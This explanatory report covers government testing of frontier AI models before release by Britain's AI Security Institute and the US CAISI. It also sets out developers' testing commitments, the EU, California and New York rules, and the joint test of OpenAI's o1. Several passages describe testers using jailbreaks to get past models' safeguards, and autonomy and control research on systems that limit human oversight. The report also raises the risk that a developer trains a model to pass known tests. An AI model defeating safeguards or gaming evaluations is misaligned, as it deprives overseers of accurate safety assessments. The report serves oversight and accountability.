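# Government testing of frontier AI models before release, and developers' commitments to submit them

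## How government testing before release works

In government testing before release, the developer of a new AI model lets a state body examine the model before customers or the public can use it. The testing concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability when released. Two bodies do most of the testing: Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, or the UK institute) and a centre in the US Commerce Department called CAISI since June 2025. A submission means that a developer gives one of these bodies access to a model before release so that the body can run its own tests. Most submissions are voluntary, and many stay undisclosed.

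Developers test their own models, but they have a conflict of interest when they judge their own products. An outside tester can check their claims without that conflict, which is the first reason for government testing given in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the institute's methods from about a year after it opened. A state tester can also draw on national security expertise that companies lack. Testing also gives governments some time to prepare, for example by showing them what the next models can do in a cyberattack. The institute was still concerned in late November 2026, when its view, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), was that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work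 on more powerful systems.

### The two institutes

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the same abbreviation. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

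Sources differ on which department hosts the institute because of a reorganisation. It began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office. Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* reported the same move. Some descriptions place the institute in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet because the core of the Cabinet Office now sits there. On 30 November, the institute's own web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still placed it within DSIT, but the fact sheet is the better authority.

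The institute grew quickly. When its chair arrived in June 2023, he found only one AI researcher in DSIT, as he recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. It has since reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

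The American centre has gone by three names. The US government announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit, and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "superintelligence", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). By 12 October, Reuters was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

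CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The centre also had no statutory basis that summer. A House committee advanced a bill in June to write it into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Limited money and staff restrict how many of the deeper tests a small centre can run, because these take weeks of expert work.

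### From agreement to access

A test starts with an agreement. At Bletchley, eleven countries and the leading developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to work together on safety evaluations. In the United States, leading companies voluntarily promised the Biden administration that they would share details of their models with the country's new institute. The British and American governments signed a memorandum in April 2024 so that their institutes could work together on testing. Confirming a test publicly without naming the model has been part of the practice from the beginning. Before the memorandum was signed, Britain had already tested one frontier model ahead of its deployment. The finance minister announced this in that year's Budget, and the AI Security Institute still did not name the model when it mentioned the test again in May.

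The UK AI Security Institute cannot examine every model, so in its first year it concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones on general-purpose capabilities. It identified them partly by the amount of computing power used in training, which tends to rise with capability. The institute conceded that this approach could miss other systems that pose risks.

The testers do much of their work before they see the model. They design and review the tests and outline the report, including the kinds of headline statement they expect to make. They call this preregistration, a term from experimental science for fixing a method before seeing the data. It saves time when a launch is close and makes it harder to change the analysis afterwards to suit a surprising result. The institute also takes early steps to keep the work secret, giving each main developer one code name and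 each pre-deployment exercise another, and limiting access to staff who need to know.

The model that the developer then submits usually differs slightly from the one it releases. A model changes until shortly before launch, and the developer saves versions of it along the way, called checkpoints. Testers may have only days if they wait for the final checkpoint. An earlier one gives them more time, but the public will never use that version. The UK institute considered doing most of its testing on such "proxy" models, provided they were sufficiently similar to the final one, but acknowledged that nobody had worked out how to define "sufficiently similar". Results from a pre-deployment test therefore apply to the released model only to the extent that the two versions behave alike.

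Access can take several forms. The most limited is the ordinary interface, through which testers send questions and receive answers much as a paying customer would. The UK institute said it needed more. It asked for both the version meant for release and a "helpful only" version, which follows instructions but lacks the usual training to refuse harmful ones. It wanted to be able to switch the other safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). It also asked for regular conversations with the developer's engineers and the results of the company's own tests.

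A government may also want to test models in a classified setting, on systems that only people with security clearance can use. A realistic account of how a hostile state or a terrorist group might use a model can itself contain secrets, and a tester who types it into a company's servers discloses them. A developer can offer weaker protection by guaranteeing that it will not log the testers' questions. Without that guarantee, the developer could also read the questions and train its next model to pass.

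### What the testers measure, and how long it takes

The UK institute's early programme covered misuse, autonomy, effects on society and the strength of safeguards. The misuse tests examined whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. The autonomy tests examined whether a model could carry out long sequences of actions in ways that limit human oversight. The work on society included the manipulation of people's beliefs. The AI Security Institute has since added research on alignment (whether systems behave as their makers intend) and control (how to oversee systems that do not).

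The least demanding method is to ask the model a set of questions. Another AI model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by experts, and the testers check its grades against human scores. In a more demanding method, the testers have the model act as an agent, with software tools and a task to complete. In cybersecurity the usual format is "capture the flag", in which the agent must break into a target computer system and find a hidden string of text, so success is easy to score. Experts can also spend days probing the model by hand, which is known as red teaming. The most laborious method is the uplift study, in which researchers give people a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task and compare the results of those who have the AI system with those of people who have, say, only internet search.

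The AI Security Institute sorted these methods into tiers because no launch schedule leaves time for all of them. It described the scheme as an ideal and a work in progress, so the scheme shows how testers think but doesn't record which tests each model received.

| Tier | When it applies | Main methods | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | First look at a model | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
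| 2, standard | Tier 1 suggests a relevant gain over earlier models | Hand-tuned prompting, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks |
| 3, elevated | A large jump in capability, or worrying results in tier 2 | Full expert red teaming, possibly uplift studies | Several weeks |

A model that raises little concern takes about a week to test, while one that worries the testers at every stage takes a month or more. The launch date does not automatically move to allow for the extra time, so testers are most likely to run out of time on the models that most need testing. The scheme also depends heavily on its first step, the automated tests. If they miss a dangerous ability, nothing triggers the later tiers, and the institute listed how often that happens as an open question.

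### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Testing covers both a model's capabilities and its safeguards, which are easy to confuse. A capability test measures what the model can do when someone gets the best performance out of it. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is for a user to get past the developer's training, filters and monitoring and use the model's dangerous capabilities.

If a tester asks a model to plan a break-in to a company's network and the model refuses, the refusal is evidence about its safeguards but not evidence that it lacks the skill. A cleverer request might bring the skill out. Testers therefore want the helpful-only version for capability tests and the release version for safeguard tests. If they have only the ordinary interface, they have to break the safeguards before they can test capabilities, and they can never be sure whether a poor answer is due to a lack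 of skill or to the safeguards.

The answers need to be considered together, because weak safeguards are a much more serious problem on a model with dangerous capabilities. When the UK institute tested publicly available models in April 2024, it found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's refusals, could defeat their safeguards, but that the models performed poorly in some of the areas tested.

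Capability tests tend to underestimate what a model can do. Better prompts, more tools or further training can draw out abilities that a hurried tester misses, and the institute said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out the most that a determined attacker could. A failed task therefore shows only that the testers did not get the model to do it in the time they had. Testers can also overestimate a model's abilities if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

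### The report, and what the public learns

The testers report their findings to the developer, ideally before launch. The developer might then, for example, strengthen a filter against a particular attack or retrain a model that complies with openly harmful requests. The institute aims to share enough for the developer to fix the problem without revealing its full testing method. In 2024, it was still working out how to tell companies about findings related to national security.

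Test results are not always published. The developer may describe the government's test in the model's system card, its own published report on capabilities, risks and tests, where it decides how to summarize the test. The institute may also publish an account, or neither may publish anything. ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, and that members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. The lack of a published result therefore doesn't show that a model went untested, since an institute may have tested it thoroughly in confidence.

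Governments can also test models after release, when they depend less on the developer for access. Government testers can use a model on public sale as anyone else can, and if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it up), they can run it on their own machines without asking. The AI Security Institute tested two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found their cyber abilities similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Tests after release come too late to inform the decision to release a model, but they give a baseline for judging the next one. They also catch changes that no earlier test could cover, such as a new tool that the developer connects to the model or a jailbreak that outsiders discover.

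### No power to stop a release

The developer decides whether to release the model, and under a voluntary agreement an institute cannot block the release. It also cannot compel a company to submit a model, insist on testing the final checkpoint or a version without safeguards, set the length of the test, or require changes based on the results. The UK institute's list of the access it needs reads as a set of requests, and the institute says it can "support" developers' safety-related decisions.

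When asked, British ministers have not committed to changing this. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, and the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. A question in the House of Lords that October about binding regulatory functions drew much the same answer. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records both exchanges. Even amid the alarm of November 2026, the prime minister asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Companies could decline that help. Other arms of a government may hold legal powers over a developer, but those powers do not come from the testing agreement.

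"Submitted", "tested" and "approved" describe different events, though press coverage can easily confuse them. A developer has submitted a model once it has given an institute access before release, even if the institute lacks the staff or time to do much with it. An institute has tested a model once it has run its own evaluations, which might mean a few days of automated questions on an early checkpoint or several weeks of experts trying to break a near-final version. An institute can also test a public model that the developer never submitted.

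Voluntary testing does not amount to approval, because it gives no one the authority to refuse a release and sets no standard for the model to meet. The AI Security Institute also wrote that the science was "too nascent" for its evaluations to serve as certification, meaning a confident assurance that a system is safe. If a system card mentions only that the UK institute tested the model, the developer is claiming just that testing took place. Readers cannot tell which version the testers had, how long they had it, or whether their findings troubled them.

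## What developers promised and what the law requires

When the British and American institutes opened, no law obliged developers to show either of them an unreleased model, so access depended on what companies had agreed to. Companies' public promises about testing are usually worded more weakly than a promise to submit models, though politicians have often described them as promises to submit. The strength of each promise depends on whether it gives a government body any part, whether testers must get the model before release, which models it covers, and how much the company may decide for itself.

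### The White House commitments of July 2023

Seven American companies made the earliest of these promises on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), which also covers the Bletchley agreement at length. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text of the July promises. The companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming" of every major public release within scope, using "independent domain experts", to test for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security. They also agreed to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations.

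These commitments do not mention government testers, and neither institute existed yet. They mention governments only in a promise to "work toward information sharing" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. A company could therefore meet its red-teaming commitment by hiring a few biologists and a security firm, without giving government officials access to the model. The Associated Press pointed out at once, in a story carried by Fortune (2023), that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

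The commitments also don't cover every new model. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. If "current" means July 2023, almost every flagship model since then is covered, but if it means the day of release, a company can match the best model on the market without the commitments applying. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version, instead compares a new model with the company's own most advanced one. This test covers a company that trails the leaders but has improved on its previous best, though not the smaller, cheaper versions that developers release alongside their flagships. Neither version explains how to measure "overall more powerful".

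The promises also have an uncertain end date. The companies intended them to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. Now that Europe and California have rules on frontier models, a company could argue that some of what it promised in 2023 has lapsed.

### The testing agreement at Bletchley Park

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, ten national governments and the European Union met the heads of the leading developers to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the British chair's statement of what the session concluded. The companies present were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

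The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations took place. Under the statement, these tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". Developers accepted a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests themselves. The statement does not commit any company to giving an institute a model, and it sets no date or form for doing so. It mentions the UK institute by name in a passage about Britain's plans to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024.

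The governments' role concerned frontier models "developed within their countries", which was awkward for Britain because most of the companies in the room were American. On a close reading, the US government was mainly responsible for ensuring that someone outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta tested their models. Britain could collaborate with the Americans, and governments planned to share results with countries where a model would be offered. Every government also remained responsible for protecting its own citizens, but none of this entitled Britain to early access.

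In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described a much firmer arrangement, a "landmark agreement" under which like-minded governments and AI companies would jointly test the safety of new models "before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". In the UK government's press release (2023), Sunak called the agreement historic and said that the two sides would test models before and after release. In the same release, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic welcomed the new institute, and Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither promised to submit a model to it.

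Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, told members of Parliament in December 2023 that the companies had "voluntarily signed up" at Bletchley to allow pre-deployment testing (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). She said new models would arrive within six months, while a British law took about a year to pass, and presented the agreement as a way to act in time.

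Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, gave the committee a slightly narrower account. He said nine developers had agreed to work with governments "to do pre-deployment testing of those models for the most extreme risks". The committee's report cites the chair's statement for this in a footnote, but that statement contains no such commitment.

### The dispute of 2024

In *Rishi Sunak struggles to implement his 'landmark' AI testing deal* (19 April 2024), Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the UK institute test a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. Politico relied on four unnamed people close to the matter for its claim about OpenAI and Meta, which were both about to release new models.

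Executives who spoke on the record did little to contradict it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", but said Anthropic was working with the institute on how it might be done. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies facing burdensome requirements in every jurisdiction and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His objection is more consistent with the wording of the chair's statement than with Sunak's speech.

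The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, noted in its newsletter that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, without giving the British testers access to it beforehand. It also relayed companies' worries about leaked trade secrets and delayed launches. It concluded that AI companies could not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests.

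An anonymous commenter in an online discussion reported hearing privately from people at the institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic that Politico's article was badly mistaken and that DeepMind was not the only developer sharing models early. The commenter added that secrecy around unreleased models made it hard to say more. This account is second-hand, and Clark's remark is hard to reconcile with Anthropic already submitting models routinely, though some limited sharing may have begun. By then the British government had publicly confirmed one pre-deployment test, of a model it would not name. That is consistent with Politico's count but doesn't prove it, since the government may not have disclosed every test.

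Others accepted the facts but asked what promise the companies had broken. Readers of the newsletter looked for a written commitment and found only the chair's statement. One suspected that the supposed agreement was only that session. Another thought that Sunak's speech and the press release made a verbal agreement very likely. On this view, the companies had broken the spirit of a verbal agreement, but nobody could accuse them of breaking a specific written commitment. The Center for AI Safety then revised its opening paragraph to set out the evidence more clearly.

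Much of the argument over whether the companies had agreed to testing concerned their failure to deny it. When reporters asked about the missing tests, the companies complained about practical difficulties but did not deny having agreed to anything. This is weak evidence either way. A denial would have been the obvious reply if there had been no agreement, but a company negotiating with the institute also had good reason not to contradict the prime minister in public.

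In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported its progress on "voluntary commitments" that it traced to the Bletchley and Seoul summits, so at least one company accepted that it had promised something at Bletchley. Those commitments did not necessarily include early access, because seven developers had also published their safety policies for the summit at Donelan's request.

The other document is the British government's reply to the parliamentary committee, from January 2025. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, the government was still working on agreements with developers for access to models before and after deployment. Access to an unreleased model requires terms on secrecy and security, so even a sincere promise would have left details to negotiate. But fourteen months after the summit, the government was seeking agreements for access that Sunak had presented as already agreed.

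The firm version of the promise nevertheless spread. The committee's May 2024 report referred to a "reported agreement" and qualified its concern about access with "if true". But in the committee's press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, its chair, Greg Clark, said without qualification that the summit had produced "an agreement that developers would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute". In September 2024, *Under the radar*, a study of AI evaluations by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, also described voluntary commitments by major companies to allow testing by the British and American institutes.

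The companies most likely agreed in conversation to some early testing and left the terms for later, while Sunak announced the result as if the terms were settled. Nobody has produced a written promise, so the charge that they broke one fails. It is fairer to criticise them for going months without either acting on the prime minister's account or correcting it.

The committee had asked the government to list the models it had tested early and name any developer that refused access. Ministers have not done so. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same early access as Google DeepMind had for its Gemini 3 model. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. Without such disclosure, outsiders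 would have had trouble checking even a precise promise from the companies.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

On 21 May 2024, a month after the Politico article, the British and South Korean governments announced a more detailed set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed them. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. The UK government's page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that other organisations joined on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and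 01.ai, bringing the total to twenty.

The clearest obligation was for each company to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. In it, the company would define the thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. It would not develop or deploy a model it could not keep below them. These are substantial promises, but the company itself sets the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them.

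The commitments are much looser about outside testing. In assessing risk, companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators, "their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, according to the full text in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The commitments do not oblige a company to make government testing possible, and without a test there are no government results for it to consider.

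The definition again left Britain in a weak position, because the home government of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI is American. The UK institute has a role with these companies only if the US government considers it an appropriate body. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the UK government listed it together with its American parent, as "Google / Google DeepMind".

Companies also promised to share details they could not publish with trusted actors, including their home governments, again "as appropriate". The commitments don't specify which details. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* proposed a list in early 2025. It includes the outside bodies hired to evaluate a model, the resources they would have, and how many weeks or months they would get. A government with this information could tell a serious outside test from a hurried one, though it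 would not have the model itself.

The last of the eight commitments requires companies to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models. A company can therefore fully meet this commitment by stating publicly that no government tests its models.

The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and a company may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The Seoul text was weaker than Bletchley's on government testing, since the Bletchley participants had at least agreed that tests should take place before deployment, but it gave the public more to check. According to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, twelve signatories had published a framework by March 2025, while IBM had only summarised its existing practices. METR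 listed six others as having published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The summit deadline had passed, so these are clear breaches that anyone can verify, in contrast to the long argument over Bletchley.

### Testing clauses in developers' own policies

After Seoul, much of the detail moved into the companies' own frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve of them in December 2025 and identified elements including conditions for stopping a deployment, timetables for evaluations, and an intention to have both internal and external oversight. External oversight can come from a government, but also from a contractor, an academic adviser, or a reviewer who reads the company's report without testing the model.

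The policies of the three developers that matter most for British and American testing leave them considerable discretion. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI promised to have third parties evaluate a model's dangerous capabilities if it judged that a deployment warranted deeper testing and if such testing was available and feasible. The company decides when these conditions are met, and it can use a private evaluator instead of a government one.

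The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives governments a more explicit role, but only if a model reaches one of the company's danger thresholds and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. In that case, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities, which would warn them about the model but not give them access to it.

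Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed more than the others. An earlier version committed the company to notify a US government body when a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic standard. Version 3, published in February 2026, relies on regular risk reports, which outside experts review in some circumstances. With that version, Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. The evidence in the risk reports comes from the company, though a reviewer may still learn a good deal from a candid one.

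None of these clauses makes a government test a condition of release. The company can also rewrite them, which weakens them as promises to a government. The Seoul commitments require it only to explain the change.

### The European Union's AI Act

Laws can remove some of that discretion. So far, though, neither the EU's AI Act nor the state laws in California and New York obliges a developer to submit every new frontier model to a government before release. (China is different: the Commons committee noted reports that the Chinese state keeps close oversight of the approval of new models.)

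The AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations falls into this category. Under Article 55, the developer itself must evaluate such a model, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and this notice may well arrive before release.

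A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model by the time they put it on the market, with a short delay allowed in some cases. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early for a suitable evaluator and found none. This is the strongest general requirement for outside testing in any of these texts, but a private firm can do the testing, and the AI Office receives a report on the model rather than the model itself.

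Article 92 of the Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself, either because the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or to investigate systemic risk. It can demand access through the ordinary interface or by deeper technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce these rules by restricting a model's access to the European market and by fining the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

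Even so, the Commission's power to demand access does not oblige developers to submit models unasked. The Commission must first make a request and give its reasons, and a developer that has received no request can release its model without waiting. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a regulator that wanted to examine an unreleased model would face an argument about whether the Act applied to it yet.

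The Commission's request for access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos shows why this could matter. Anthropic first previewed the model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. A developer in that position can argue that it has not yet put the model on the European market, although others are already using it. If the argument succeeds, the Commission has to rely on the company's cooperation, much as Britain does, but if it fails, the company could be fined for refusing. Either way, requesting access after a company has announced a model and shared it with outsiders is different from requiring every developer to undergo a test before launch.

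### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and explains how far outside evaluators took part. Similarly to the Seoul commitments, with their phrase "if at all", the law requires companies to disclose outsiders' involvement but not to involve them.

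The state receives some information about unreleased models. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report serious safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. These provisions don't give the office the right to test a model or delay its release.

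Under SB 53, a developer that fails to comply with its own published framework breaks the law, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer voluntarily promised in its framework to give CAISI every frontier model a month before launch, breaking that promise would be illegal in California. This gives a cautious company a reason to leave the promise out, or to add "where appropriate".

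Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, subject to amendments that brought it close to the Californian law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill would also have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that provision. It too would have left the initial judgment of risk to the developer.

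### Britain and the US federal government

The two governments that do most of the testing have been slower to legislate than the European Union or California. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on national emergencies, to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government and share the results of their own safety tests. It did not require them to give the government access to the models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his own order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework.

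In Britain, the government's reply to the committee promised a law to put the institute on a statutory footing. According to Wiggin, however, the law was meant to strengthen the institute's role in "leading voluntary collaboration", so it might not have compelled anyone to submit a model. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that when an MP asked in mid-2025 about mandatory pre-deployment tests, the minister again said that AI legislation was coming. By October, in another answer recorded by Parallel Parliament, the government was describing the institute's work as "voluntary collaboration".

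The question returned to the Commons in May 2026, when Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, pointed out that the institute's analysis of models before release had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images. In the exchange, published by Westminster Brief, the minister cited existing rules on how people use AI and new powers over illegal content from chatbots. Those rules concern what a product does once it is in use, and would not have required xAI to submit Grok to the institute.

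| Promise or law | What it requires | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Internal and external red-teaming of major new models within scope, and a public report on each | Releasing a covered model without outside red-teaming or a report; refusing a government tester is not a breach |
| Bletchley statement (November 2023) | Collaboration between developers and governments on testing before and after deployment, with no procedure or deadline | Hard to establish from the text; at most, refusing all cooperation |
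| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | A published safety framework, limits on intolerable risk, and an explanation of any government role | Publishing no framework, or deploying a model whose risks exceed the company's own limits |
| Developers' own policies | Whatever the company has written; outside testing is largely at its discretion | Skipping a step that the policy makes unconditional |
| EU AI Act | The developer's own evaluation of models with systemic risk, notice to the Commission, and access if the Commission formally demands it | Failing to evaluate or notify, or refusing a valid demand for access |
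| EU code of practice (signatories only) | A model report to the AI Office by launch, and independent evaluators unless an exception applies | Sending no report, or omitting outside evaluators without a valid exception |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that the developer follows, a report with each new frontier model, and incident reports to the state | Missing or misleading publications, unreported incidents, or departing from the framework |
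| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A published framework, and incident reports to the state within 72 hours | Failing to publish the framework or report an incident |

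## What the tests of OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.5 found

Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can ignore what the testers find. Judging whether testing changes anything requires looking at what the developer learned from completed tests, what it changed before release, and whether it waited for the results before releasing the model. Two tests of OpenAI models allow a fairly close look at these questions. In late 2024, a joint American and British test found o1 roughly as capable as models already on sale. In the spring of 2026, the UK institute tested GPT-5.5 and found that it could carry out a long simulated cyberattack and that its safeguards had a serious weakness. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but the institute could not confirm that the changes worked.

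### The joint test of o1

On 5 December 2024, OpenAI released o1, one of the first models trained to reason through a problem at length before answering. The UK institute and the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) had tested a version of it and shared their findings with OpenAI before the release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The results became public on 18 December. The two institutes had run a similar test that autumn on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and regularly got past its safeguards, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

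In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe their period of access to o1 as "limited" without giving a number of days. They had time to try out the tests on practice tasks and then run the full set twice, correcting problems before each run. The tests covered cyber capabilities, biology, and software and AI development. The published results do not cover o1's safeguards. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the model's attempts at the American cyber tasks.

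The testers compared o1 with four models that were already available: OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and the older and newer versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These comparisons are more useful for judging risk than the raw scores, because a new model adds little danger if its skills are already widely available.

| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges, solved at least once in ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
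| UK: cyber tasks for a technical person with no security training | 79% | 90% |
| UK: cyber tasks at "apprentice" level (one to three years' experience) | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine learning models (100% = best human result) | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks | 57% | 58% |

(One summary in the technical report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46%, but the detailed results and NIST's summary both give 36%.)

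OpenAI's o1 stood out only in cryptography. In the American cyber test, it solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. Even this lead was uncertain, since each score had a standard error of about eight percentage points. In biology, the American testers asked multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Human experts did better than o1 in four of the five categories and about as well at reading data from tables. Software for analysing genetic sequences improved o1's results on questions about DNA and proteins. The UK institute did not publish its own biology findings.

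US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged several limits to their tests. The early version of o1 had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. The testers worked around these faults, but a version better suited to tools might have scored higher. The tested version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. The testers spent far less on computing than a human would have cost for the same work, which may have held the scores down. Most of UK AISI's cyber tasks were at the two lowest levels of difficulty, and only two were at expert level. UK AISI said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities. Both institutes warned against treating the results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate for release.

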